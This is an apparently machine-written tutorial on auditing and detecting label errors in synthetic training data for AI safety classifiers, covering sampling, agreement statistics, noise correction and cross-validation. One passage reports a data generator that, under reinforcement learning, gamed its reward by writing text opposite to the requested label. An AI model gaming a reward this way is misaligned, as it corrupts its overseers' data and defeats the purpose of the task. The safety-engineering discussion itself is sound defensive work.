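# Finding Mislabeled Examples in Automatically Labeled Training Data for Safety Classifiers

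## How safety classifiers get automatic labels, and how those labels go wrong

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that classifies text going into or coming out of a language model as harmful or harmless. It usually runs beside the language model. An input classifier checks the user's prompt before the language model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. The application can then block the exchange, log it or send it to a person. Safety classifiers learn from example texts labeled "harmful" or "harmless".

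Early moderation datasets got their labels from people. Language models now produce many of these labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on an openly released input classifier, describes model-written data as "a standard alternative to human annotation". The developer writes a policy that defines what counts as harmful and what is allowed, and a language model uses it to generate examples, labels or both. A synthetic label is one that comes from a model or a generation pipeline, with no person deciding it. An example is mislabeled when its label differs from the one the policy gives when applied carefully, and some synthetic labels are wrong in this way. Finding the mislabeled examples among many correct ones takes a mix of sampling, statistics and rereading.

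Developers have reasons to generate training data instead of relying only on public moderation datasets. As *HaloGuard 1.0* points out, a collected dataset often reflects the labeling policy and phrasing of its source rather than the policy the developer wants to enforce. A written policy is also easy to change, so when a new threat appears, the developer can edit the text and generate new data. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a small classifier built at Apple, also cites coverage of the risk categories and privacy compliance.

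The drawback of automatic labeling is that nobody reads most of the data. Ilin and colleagues generated a million queries, half safe and half unsafe, and HaloGuard's corpus has 1,259,451 records. At one minute per record, one person would need about 21,000 hours, or roughly ten working years, to read HaloGuard's corpus.

### One pipeline from policy to classifier

In January 2025, Anthropic published an influential version of this method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). It was designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. The paper calls its written policy a constitution and prints one for chemical weapons. The half that defines harmful content covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponizing any Schedule 1 chemical (those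 on the most tightly controlled list under the Chemical Weapons Convention), as well as attempts to get around export controls and order screening.

The harmless half is much longer. It lists everyday chemistry, such as common medications or the chemistry of cooking, and ordinary subjects like gardening. It also lists phishing scams, counterfeit money and other harms that have nothing to do with chemistry. A request for help with a phishing scam therefore counts as *harmless*, because detecting such scams isn't this classifier's job. The classifier's prompt template also has a rule that any attempt to teach the model a cipher is harmful, whatever the message says. The true label of an example is therefore the one the policy assigns, and labeling by common sense about danger can produce errors in both directions.

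Generation starts with a helpful-only model, a language model trained to be helpful but not harmless, so it seldom refuses. This model writes queries that span the policy's categories, then writes both harmful and harmless responses to each query. Another prompted step filters out any refusals. The description includes no separate labeling step, which implies that each text takes its label from the instruction that produced it. For example, a query written for "purifying restricted chemicals" would be labeled harmful, and one written for "explaining high-school chemistry" harmless.

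The pipeline then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing existing ones, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), adding known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes. Each variant keeps the label of its original because the changes should preserve meaning. For some of their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks (automated red teaming), and they mixed in ordinary harmless text.

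The last step is fine-tuning. The input classifier is a language model trained to produce the verdict as its next token. The output classifier scores a response at every token, so that the application can cut the response off partway. Its training loss compares the score at each token with one label for the complete text, so a wrong label on a 500-token response enters the loss 500 times.

Labels on harmless examples matter as much as labels on harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless half of the policy, keeping the pool of ordinary benign text in both cases. Including the generated examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. Their explanation is that a developer sets the blocking threshold by looking at harmless queries, so a classifier that separates those cleanly can use a stricter threshold.

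### Where a label comes from

Labeling a generated example by the instruction that produced it takes no extra work, and the label is correct exactly when the generator followed that instruction. Every generated example in Ilin and colleagues' setup comes with a label, but they warn that "all initial labels should be considered weak" until they have been through a cleaning step.

A developer can instead have a model read the finished text and label it. This can catch cases where the generator didn't follow its instruction, but it also adds the labeler's own mistakes. The labeler may be the same model as the generator, or a closely related one that tends to misread the same kinds of text.

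Labels can also be derived from earlier labels by rule, without checking the text again. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) label some of their training data this way for a small classifier of the same name, which Fastino Labs released in May 2026. The classifier predicts whether a text is safe, which of 14 harm categories it falls under, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies a prompt uses. The safety labels come unchanged from WildGuardTrain, a public dataset whose labels Zaratiana and colleagues describe as human-annotated. For examples marked unsafe, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the text and its safety label and asked for a harm category and, for prompts, a jailbreak strategy. They labeled examples marked safe "benign" for both by default, without showing them to GPT-4.1.

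If a harmful roleplay prompt is mislabeled "safe", it also gets two other wrong labels, no harm category and no jailbreak strategy. The three labels agree with each other, so checking them for consistency won't reveal the mistake. The opposite mistake also spreads. When a harmless prompt is mislabeled "unsafe", GPT-4.1 receives it with that label and is asked to choose one of 14 categories, which include "other" but no option for harmless prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues say that the added labels are only weak supervision. They don't argue that errors spread this way, but it follows from the design.

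By default, GLiGuard changes a verdict from safe to unsafe whenever it predicts any harm category other than "benign", so the category prediction can catch harmful content that the safety prediction missed. This check is less useful than it appears if the category labels copy the errors of the safety labels.

Augmented examples also have derived labels. The *HaloGuard 1.0* pipeline translates harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts into 46 languages and copies the English label to each translation instead of labeling it separately. Translations make up 779,141 of its training and evaluation records. One wrong label on an English original can therefore be repeated in dozens of languages, and counting those copies as independent errors would overstate the number of separate mistakes.

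### How the labels go wrong

The simplest failure occurs when a generator doesn't follow its instruction. The developer asks for a harmless prompt about persuasion, the model writes a request for ways to deceive an elderly relative, and the pipeline labels it harmless. Ilin and colleagues inadvertently caused an extreme form of this failure. They wanted difficult training examples, so they used reinforcement learning to reward their generator when the classifier's prediction was far from the intended label. The generator learned to earn this reward by writing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text. The classifier then had a high loss because its prediction was right and the label was wrong. The scores alone didn't reveal the problem. The researchers were surprised that the new data helped so little, and they found the cause when they read the examples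 by hand.

A generator's refusal can enter the dataset labeled as a harmful prompt. For example, a developer may ask for a prompt that seeks malware, and the generator answers "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". Sharma and colleagues call filtering out refusals and off-topic text crucial, and note that even helpful-only models sometimes refuse. Translation can cause the same problem, since a model asked to translate a harmful prompt may refuse in the target language. The first case HaloGuard's developers noticed was a refusal in Swahili that had passed an English keyword filter. It was labeled harmless, which is arguably correct under the policy, but a harmful label would have taught the classifier to treat polite refusals as harmful.

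Boundary examples, which are close to the line the policy draws, tend to fail in the other direction, with text meant to be harmless coming out harmful. Suppose a developer wants a harmless question about fire investigation and the generator writes, "How do investigators recognize arson, and which methods do they usually miss?" The first half is harmless, but the second half is about evading detection, which HaloGuard's violence policy lists as harmful under arson. A useful boundary example has to stay close to the harmful topic, so a few extra words can easily make it harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* has a dedicated check for this drift, because an example labeled harmless that contains usable instructions teaches the classifier that unsafe content is safe. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with automated red teaming, which produced supposedly benign examples that were too similar to the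 harmful categories and made the data noisier. They left the red-teaming data out when training their chemical-weapons classifiers.

Paraphrasing can change a text's intent without changing its label. In one prompt, Ilin and colleagues tell a model to preserve the meaning of a text and change its tense. "How do I forge a concert ticket?" could then become "How did people forge concert tickets?", which reads like a question about history. Whether the harmful label is now wrong depends on the policy. HaloGuard's generation prompt classes a perpetrator's request in the past tense as a disguised jailbreak, so the label might still be right there, but it would be wrong under a policy with a generous exception for historical discussion. In another prompt, Ilin and colleagues ask the model to keep the original meaning and, a few lines later, to replace some words with offensive words that sound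 the same. It is hard to see how a model could reliably do both. When translation changes the intent, it usually softens it. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes translations that sanitize a harmful request, hedge its intent or shrink it to a summary, and any such translation that keeps the harmful label is a possible error.

The remaining failures come from labelers that read the text after it is generated. Such a labeler may react to vocabulary and mark "How do I kill a frozen program?" as unsafe because it contains the word "kill". Zaratiana and colleagues found real cases when they inspected public benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare classifiers. One benchmark labels the prompt "How can I avoid inadvertently becoming involved in illegal gambling schemes?" as unsafe, although the person is asking how to stay away from illegal gambling. A classifier trained on many labels of this kind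 learns to react to keywords, and then blocks teachers, journalists and security staff who need to use the same words.

A labeler may also misread a clause in the policy. The harmful half of Anthropic's chemical-weapons policy begins with any conversation about any Schedule-1 chemical "covering these topics", followed by the list. A question about how hospitals treat exposure to sarin, a nerve agent on Schedule 1, covers none of the listed topics, so the policy doesn't count it as harmful. A labeler that ignores everything after "any Schedule-1 chemical" marks it as harmful, along with every similar question in the dataset. Safety training may make this error more likely. Sharma and colleagues got worse classifiers when they started from a model already trained to be harmless. They suspect that such a model's broader idea of harm (treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, for instance)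 conflicts with their narrow definition. They tested this on classifiers, not labelers, but a labeler with the same training would plausibly have the same tendency.

A classifier can learn a wrong rule even when its training labels are correct. An early version of HaloGuard's training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. Every label could have been correct, and the classifier still learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The fix was to translate harmless examples too, since relabeling would not have helped.

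### Mislabeled, hard, or undecided

Some correct labels look like mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* builds its data around pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that share a topic and much of their vocabulary but differ in intent. The harmless prompt might ask how forensic chemists identify the fuel used in a fire. A half-trained classifier may confidently call it harmful, and so may a hurried reader, but the label "harmless" is correct. Such examples teach the classifier to distinguish harmful prompts from similar harmless ones, so a cleaning method that discards every example whose label a model rates as unlikely will remove some of the most useful data along with the errors.

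Some texts can't be labeled by applying the policy. Zaratiana and colleagues list benchmark prompts such as "Yes, that is the one.", which annotators had marked unsafe because of the conversation around it. Without that conversation, no policy can settle the label. In other cases the text is clear but the policy may be incomplete. For example, one benchmark marks people's accounts of their own injuries or past self-harm as harmful. If the policy doesn't specify whether such accounts count as harmful, correcting the label amounts to amending the policy, and the amendment should be made there.

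HaloGuard's developers used a similar division when they reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with benchmark labels. Judging each case against their own constitution, they found 731 benchmark mislabels, 648 classifier errors and 41 cases that were ambiguous under the policy. I wouldn't read much into the first number alone, because the developers were grading their own product by their own rules. A benchmark label that violates HaloGuard's policy may correctly apply the policy its annotators were using. The review also covered test labels, so it gives no error rate for HaloGuard's training data. The same division would still work well for training data, because a reviewer who can only answer "right" or "wrong" has to force ambiguous cases into one of the two, and the error count then depends on which one the reviewer tends to choose.

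### Types of label noise and their notation

Researchers call label errors noise, and the methods for finding them rest on assumptions about what the noise looks like. Write y* for the true label, the one the policy gives, and ỹ for the given label, the one in the dataset. Two probabilities describe how they differ:

- a = P(labeled harmful | truly harmless)
- b = P(labeled harmless | truly harmful)

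In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 generated texts are truly harmless and 300 are truly harmful, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.10.

| | Given label ỹ: harmless | Given label ỹ: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **True label y*: harmless** (700) | 686 (rate 1 − a) | 14 (rate a) |
| **True label y*: harmful** (300) | 30 (rate b) | 270 (rate 1 − b) |

Of the 1,000 examples, 44 are mislabeled, a noise rate of 4.4%. A reviewer sees only the assigned labels, not the correct ones. Of the 284 texts labeled harmful, 14 are actually harmless, so 4.9% of the harmful labels are wrong. This rate is easily confused with the share of harmless texts that are labeled harmful, which is 14 in 700, or 2%.

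Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability, so a equals b. At the same overall noise rate, about 31 of the harmless texts and 13 of the harmful ones would then have wrong labels. Class-conditional noise allows a and b to differ, as they do in the table, but every text within a class has the same chance of being mislabeled. The failures described above give little reason to expect symmetric noise, because refusals stored as harmful prompts raise a, boundary examples with harmful detail raise b, and nothing makes the two effects equal in size.

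There is also little reason to expect every example in a class to have the same risk of a wrong label. A harmless question that mentions sarin is more likely to be mislabeled than one about gardening. When the probability of an error depends on the example's content, the noise is called instance-dependent, and the error rates a and b are then averages over very different texts.

Suppose that all 14 wrong "harmful" labels in the table fall on questions about treating nerve-agent exposure, and that the dataset contains exactly 14 such questions. The table doesn't change, so a is still 0.02, but the error rate is 100% for these questions and zero for the other 686 harmless texts. This is a consistent labeler error, meaning that a whole kind of example gets the same wrong label. If the 14 errors were scattered at random, most would sit among similar texts with correct labels, and training would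 tend to average them out. Here the classifier learns that first aid for nerve-agent victims is a harmful subject, because every training example on that subject is labeled harmful.

A labeler that misread a policy clause would probably misread it again on a second pass, so agreement between the two passes would be weak evidence that the label is correct. The dataset doesn't contain the correct label, y*. Someone has to determine it by reading examples against the policy, and with a million records that means reading a sample.

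## Checking a random sample against the policy to estimate the error rate

Before running any detection method, developers need a reference sample, a random sample of examples whose labels people have carefully checked against the policy. Developers cannot tell from a detector's output alone what the noise rate is or what share of the detector's flags are right.

Suppose reviewers read 400 random examples and find 24 wrong labels. A detector flags 30 of the same examples, including 15 of the 24 with wrong labels. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 50%, and its recall, the share of wrong labels it flags, is about 63%. Without the reviewers' verdicts, the developer would know how many examples were flagged but not how many of those flags were right.

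Reading only the flagged examples can't replace checking a random sample, though it takes less work. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of a safety classifier that scored pretraining documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Of 975 documents scored as severe, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets and source code. The audit covered only documents with a score of 3 or more, so it showed that the classifier's precision was low but gave no information about harmful documents scored below 3.

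### From a frozen policy to a verdict

An audit should check every label against the same version of the policy. A label that was right under last month's version may be wrong under this month's, so an audit that mixes versions counts policy changes as labeling errors. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert-checked set in which every label is tied to a fixed policy version. When the policy changes, experts relabel the same items under the new version, and comparing the two sets of labels shows the effect of the change.

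The developer draws examples at random within each combination of assigned label and policy category, so that some examples from small groups are checked. If the pipeline copies labels, as HaloGuard's does from English originals to translations, the developer can sample all records to estimate how much of the training data is mislabeled, or only the originals to estimate how often the labeler made a mistake.

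The given label should be hidden from reviewers, because a reviewer who sees "harmful" beside a borderline question about poisons may look for reasons to agree. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck labels in public datasets. They shuffled the examples and showed the experts neither the original label nor the one their models proposed.

**Two reviewers should apply the policy separately.** Each records a verdict and the clause that decides it. If a reviewer marks the question about hospital treatment of sarin exposure as harmful and cites "any Schedule-1 chemical", whoever resolves the dispute can see that the reviewer ignored the rest of the policy's sentence. The cited clause may not be the reviewer's real reason. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) warns that people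 often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. But the citation still lets someone else check whether the policy supports the verdict.

When the two reviewers disagree, they can discuss the case, or a third person can decide it, preferably someone who maintains the policy. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers safety labels for requests that include images, adjudicators received 4,032 cases in which two annotators disagreed and another 932 in which the annotators agreed but a separate model assessment differed. Reviewing cases of the second kind can reveal mistakes that both annotators made, unless the model made the same mistake.

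**Reviewers need a separate outcome for cases the policy does not decide.** In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content-moderation benchmark, experts mark each case as "decidable" or "underdetermined" under the policy text. In the sample of 400, suppose reviewers find 24 labels wrong, 364 right and 12 undecided. The error rate is 6.0% if the undecided cases count as right and 9.0% if they count as wrong. Publishing all three counts is better than choosing one of these rates.

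### How often reviewers agree on harm

Raw agreement can look high when one label dominates. Two reviewers who each mark a random 5% of examples as harmful, without reading them, will agree on 90.5% of the examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

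Published figures for reviewer agreement vary with the reviewers and the examples. The two annotators in *Guarding with Judgment* chose between allowing, warning, reviewing and refusing, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. *HarmThoughts* (2026) tested 12 candidates for labeling harmful behavior in sentences from models' reasoning, and kept the eight who scored above 60%. These eight formed two groups of four, which reached 0.74 and 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers.

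Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, found agreement of only 0.55 on whether prompts were harmful or harmless. They had deliberately chosen difficult prompts, to which a classifier gave a 35% to 65% probability of harm. A random sample contains many easier prompts, so agreement should usually be higher. Their new human labels matched those in the source dataset, WildGuardMix, for 72% of prompts, but the other 28% isn't an estimate of WildGuardMix's error rate, because the easy prompts are missing.

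Reviewers agree more often after discussing the examples. In Nahum and colleagues' audit, the two experts agreed on 75.7% of disputed examples before discussion and 93.2% after, and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85. They were judging whether a text was consistent with its source, not whether it was harmful. Discussion corrects slips, but it also lets one reviewer defer to the other, so agreement before discussion is a better measure of how clear the policy is.

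Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so Tian and colleagues also compare their verdicts with expert labels. If agreement between reviewers is low, Tian and colleagues review the policy or the reviewers' training. Reviewers who agree with each other but not with the experts have probably misread the policy in the same way.

### How much 400 examples can show

If the 400 examples are a simple random sample of the whole dataset, 24 wrong labels give an estimated noise rate of 6.0%. Another 400 would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty, with p̂ for the observed rate, n for the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

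[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p̂ = 0.06 and n = 400, the interval is about 4.1% to 8.8%. In a dataset of a million examples, that is about 41,000 to 88,000 wrong labels. Finding the same 6.0% error rate in a sample of 1,600 would narrow the interval to about 4.9% to 7.3%, so quadrupling the sample size roughly halves the width.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 3.7% to 8.3% here, which is close enough. It works badly near 0% and 100%, where label audits often end up. If reviewers find no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the dataset is certain to have none. The Wilson interval is asymmetric near these extremes. In *DANGERLENS* (2026), for example, an annotator confirmed 107 of 110 terms that a model judge had rated as explicit hazards (97.3%), which gives a Wilson interval of 92.3% to 99.1%.

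If a random sample of n examples from a category contains no errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the category's error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 5% for a sample of 60 and about 1% for a sample of 300.

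Spreading 400 readings over 200 policy categories leaves two per category. The approximation fails for such small numbers, but if both examples are clean, the exact equation, (1 − p)² = 0.05, gives an upper limit of 78%. A category with half its labels wrong would still produce two clean examples a quarter of the time. If one of the two is wrong, the Wilson interval for that category runs from about 9% to 91%. Lowering every category's limit to 5% would take 12,000 readings even if all were clean. A developer who can't read that many can combine related categories, or read 60 or more examples from each of the few categories where errors would do the most damage.

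The sample can also miss a consistent labeler error. Suppose the labeler misapplied one clause of the policy and mislabeled 1,000 similar questions in a dataset of a million. A random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The overall error-rate estimate would still be sound, since these questions are only 0.1% of the data, but the classifier could learn the wrong rule for that subject.

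### Reweighting a stratified sample

When a developer samples some groups more heavily than their share of the dataset, the sample's raw error rate no longer estimates the overall error rate. For example, if a dataset has 800,000 examples labeled harmless and 200,000 labeled harmful, and reviewers read 200 of each, examples labeled harmful make up half the sample but only a fifth of the dataset.

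| Given label | Examples in dataset | Examples read | Wrong labels found | Error rate | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 800,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 16,000 |
| Harmful | 200,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 400 | 24 | 3.6% after weighting | 36,000 |

The reviewers again found 24 errors in 400 examples, but the estimate is now 3.6% because each group's error rate is weighted by the group's size (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%). The 95% interval is roughly 1.8% to 5.4%.

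The table also gives the error rates a and b from the notation above. Of the estimated 196,000 truly harmful texts in the dataset, 180,000 are labeled harmful and 16,000 are labeled harmless. So b is 16,000/196,000, or about 8%, and the same calculation gives a ≈ 2.5%.

Some published audits need this kind of weighting before their results can be read as overall rates. Reviewers for *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images with requests and responses, checked 100 images in each of 15 harm categories, along with one request and one response per image. They judged 94.3% of the 4,500 items correct, but small categories have as much weight in that figure as large ones.

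A developer can also give each example its own chance of selection instead of using fixed groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate the share of content people view that breaks a policy. The system is more likely to draw items that many people saw and that a safety model scored as risky, and it weights each drawn item by the inverse of its selection probability. The risk score affects only which items Pinterest labels. At a fixed labeling budget, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

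A label audit could use a detector's suspicion score in the same way, within limits. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling in proportion to the score cut the interval's width by about 46%, but using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. With such extreme sampling, a violation that had little chance of selection gets a huge weight if it is drawn, which can change the estimate substantially. Every example also needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for examples that could never be sampled.

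### Correcting for reviewer error

Reviewers sometimes mark a correct label as wrong. Because most labels in a usable dataset are correct, even a low rate of such mistakes can considerably inflate the estimated error rate.

Let r be the probability that reviewers catch a wrong label and f the probability that they call a correct one wrong. If the true noise rate is θ, the rate they will observe on average is:

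observed rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

θ = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

In the simple random sample, reviewers marked 24 of the 400 labels as wrong, an observed error rate of 6.0%. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong labels (r = 0.90) and mistakenly flag 2% of correct ones (f = 0.02), the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 4.5%. At that rate, about 18 of the 400 labels are wrong. The reviewers would have caught about 16 of these, and the other 8 labels they flagged would be correct.

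With these values of r and f, the audit overstates the noise rate when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − r), or about 17%. Above that point, missed errors outnumber false alarms, so the audit understates the noise rate.

The developer has to measure r and f. One way is to have policy experts decide the correct labels for a separate set of examples, then give those examples to the ordinary reviewers without the answers. If the reviewers catch 90 of 100 wrong labels and wrongly reject 6 of 300 correct ones, Lee and colleagues' method, which includes the uncertainty in both measurements, gives an interval of about 1.4% to 8.0%. The uncorrected interval of 4.1% to 8.8% is narrower but ignores reviewer error.

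Small changes in f have a large effect on the corrected rate. If f is 0.05 instead of 0.02, the corrected rate falls from 4.5% to 1.2%. If f is above 0.06, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments are similar, sets negative results to zero. In a label audit, such a zero would mean that the reviewers are too inaccurate to measure so low a rate, not that the data is clean. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unstable when r and f are close. With r = 0.6 and f = 0.4, it multiplies any sampling error in the observed rate by five.

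The formula assumes that r and f are the same in the dataset as on the check set. Reviewers probably make more mistakes on boundary examples, so a check set full of easy cases will overstate their accuracy. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their check set with the same random procedure as the main sample. No check set can correct for experts misreading a policy clause, because their verdicts define the right answer.

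### Why a model's disagreement rate is not an error rate

Relabeling the complete dataset with a language model and counting the disagreements can't replace this reading. The count includes the model's own errors, and it misses every example where the model and the dataset have the same wrong label.

Suppose 6% of the labels are wrong and the model is wrong on 10% of examples. If the two sets of errors don't overlap, the model disagrees with 16% of the labels. If the model repeats all of the labeler's errors and adds some of its own, it disagrees with only 4% of the labels, and all of those labels are correct. The disagreement rate doesn't show how much the errors overlap. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about scoring classifiers against imperfect human labels: without an assumption about how the two sets of errors relate,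 nobody can recover the classifier's true accuracy.

Nahum and colleagues measured the gap between the share of labels that models disputed and the share that were wrong in four datasets of human-labeled text. Their group of models, which included GPT-4, disputed between 17.5% and 39.4% of the labels. After experts reread the disputed examples, the error rates were between 6.2% and 21.2%. In the dataset with the most disputes, fewer than half of the disputed labels were wrong. The experts reread only disputed examples, so they would have missed any error that the models shared with the original label, and the true rates may be higher. These models are now old and the task wasn't harm classification, so the gap may differ in current safety data.

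Labels can be wrong even when the disagreement rate is low. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used two recent models from different companies to relabel 150 items from public safety benchmarks. The models' kappas were 0.89 and 0.87 with the existing labels and 0.92 with each other. Scattered errors are therefore unlikely to be common, but two models can misread a policy clause in the same way.

### When the policy is at fault

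Reviewers sometimes disagree repeatedly about the same clause because the policy is ambiguous. Suppose the reviewers of the 400 examples disagree on 30, and 19 of those disagreements are about an exception for "educational discussion". One reviewer applies the exception to any question phrased as curiosity, and the other applies it only to questions that don't ask for a usable method. The text supports both readings, so if either were counted as an error, the noise rate would partly reflect a flaw in the policy. Reviewing more examples would only produce more of the same disagreements.

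*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers a practical test for such clauses. A statement is consequentially ambiguous if people applying it to realistic cases regularly disagree because its terms support several defensible readings. How vague or precise a clause sounds is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it will divide reviewers.

Reviewers can also disagree because they misunderstood the task or because the policy is unclear. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 conversations with a language model, each rated by 123 people who were supposed to judge only the model's reply. Some raters marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, which clearer task instructions could fix. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't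 clearly say whether such replies were acceptable, so more training wouldn't have resolved these disagreements.

Rewriting an ambiguous clause often means choosing between views of what counts as harm, so the policy's owner should make the decision rather than the reviewers. Because the new wording creates a new version of the policy, the reviewers need to reread every sampled example the change could affect, including those they had agreed on, before anyone quotes an error rate for that version.

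## Using cross-validation to flag disputed labels

Checking a random sample shows roughly how many labels are wrong but leaves nearly all the wrong ones in the data. A developer can look for them by training a model on the dataset and flagging every label that differs from the model's prediction.

Comparing a label with a model's prediction fails if the model trained on the label being checked. Suppose a labeler marked "How do I kill a frozen program?" as harmful. After several passes over the data, a large enough model can predict "harmful" for that sentence with near certainty, even if it classifies every similar question as harmless. Its prediction then matches the wrong label, so the comparison doesn't flag the error. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports that models tend to memorize incorrect labels.

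*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measures how fitting wrong labels affects noise estimates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 8% to 58% of the labels wrong. Once a model had fitted its wrong labels, noise estimates based on its predictions and feature margins fell to between 0% and 6%. The paper also proposes a different audit of the trained model, which recovers 54% to 96% of the true noise rate, and at least 93% of the examples it counts are mislabeled. A trained model therefore retains some information about which labels were wrong, but its predictions are a poor source of it. It is still unknown whether the audit works as well on text labeled by a language model.

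### K-fold cross-validation, step by step

Cross-validation avoids the problem by training several models, each on part of the data. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, used it to filter out suspect labels. With K = 5, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the examples into five parts, called folds, with the same share of harmful labels in each (stratified folds).
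2. Set fold 1 aside and train a model on folds 2 to 5.
3. Use that model to predict the probability of "harmful" for every example in fold 1, and store the results.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, starting from a fresh model each time.
5. Compare each stored probability with the label in the dataset.

Every example now has an out-of-fold prediction, which comes from a model that did not train on it. If the other folds contain many correctly labeled questions about crashed software, the model might give the frozen-program question a 4% probability of being harmful. The dataset labels it harmful, so the developer flags it.

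The simplest rule is to flag an example whenever the more probable label isn't the given one. A developer with limited time for review can instead sort the examples by the probability of their given label, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, call self-confidence, and start reading at the bottom. (The developers of Shieldstral, another safety classifier, use "cross-validation filtering" for a check by a second language model, which is not K-fold cross-validation.)

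Each of the K models trains on (K − 1)/K of the data, so the whole run takes about as much compute as K − 1 trainings on the full dataset. Moving from five folds to ten raises the compute from about four full trainings to about nine, and raises each model's training set from 80% to 90% of the data. The larger training set could matter with 500 examples, but probably not with a million.

The developer also has to keep the held-out labels from influencing training indirectly. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, recommends creating the folds before learning anything from the data. It also warns that assessment data becomes part of development once a result from it affects another decision. For example, if a developer picks the number of training passes that gives the best agreement with the held-out labels, the wrong labels among them affect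 that choice.

Even with clean folds, the models train on whatever errors the other folds contain. Brodley and Friedl acknowledge that a filter built from mislabeled data will make some mistakes. Scattered errors do limited damage, but a consistent error, such as labeling every question about treating sarin exposure as harmful, appears in all five folds. Each model learns the error and repeats it on the questions it didn't train on, so the out-of-fold predictions agree with the wrong labels. Brodley and Friedl also warn that when one mechanism labels all the data, high cross-validation accuracy may only mean that the model has fitted the mechanism's systematic errors.

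Comparing the flags with the reference sample gives their precision and recall, as long as the original labels stay in the data during this run, including those the reviewers rejected. Correcting the rejected labels first would remove the errors the method is supposed to find.

### Which model to use

A model other than the safety classifier can check the labels. Northcutt and colleagues' method works with any model that outputs class probabilities, including logistic regression and neural networks.

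Training a linear model on embeddings takes little compute. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and logistic regression learns one weight for each number. The developer computes the embeddings once and reuses them for every fold, so training five models on a million examples is quick. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a five-fold run with logistic regression that produced an out-of-fold prediction for each of the 870,514 apps in its dataset. The embedding model must not have been trained on the labels under review. An earlier version of the safety classifier would be a bad choice, because its embeddings could already reflect the wrong labels.

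A linear model may not separate intent from topic. If the embeddings mostly capture topic, the model gives the harmful and harmless prompts in a HaloGuard pair about the same probability of being harmful, and cross-validation flags one of the two correct labels. Brodley and Friedl describe the general problem, in which an algorithm discards good data because it can't represent the concept it is meant to learn.

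A small fine-tuned encoder, a language model trained further to classify whole texts, has a better chance of learning the difference between a question about detecting arson and one about getting away with it. But it needs a separate fine-tuning run for each fold and can memorize particular phrasings more easily. It would make sense to try both models on a subset that includes the reference sample and keep the one whose flags more often prove correct. Average accuracy against the given labels is a worse guide, because a model can raise it by reproducing the labeler's mistakes.

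### Unequal classes and uneven probabilities

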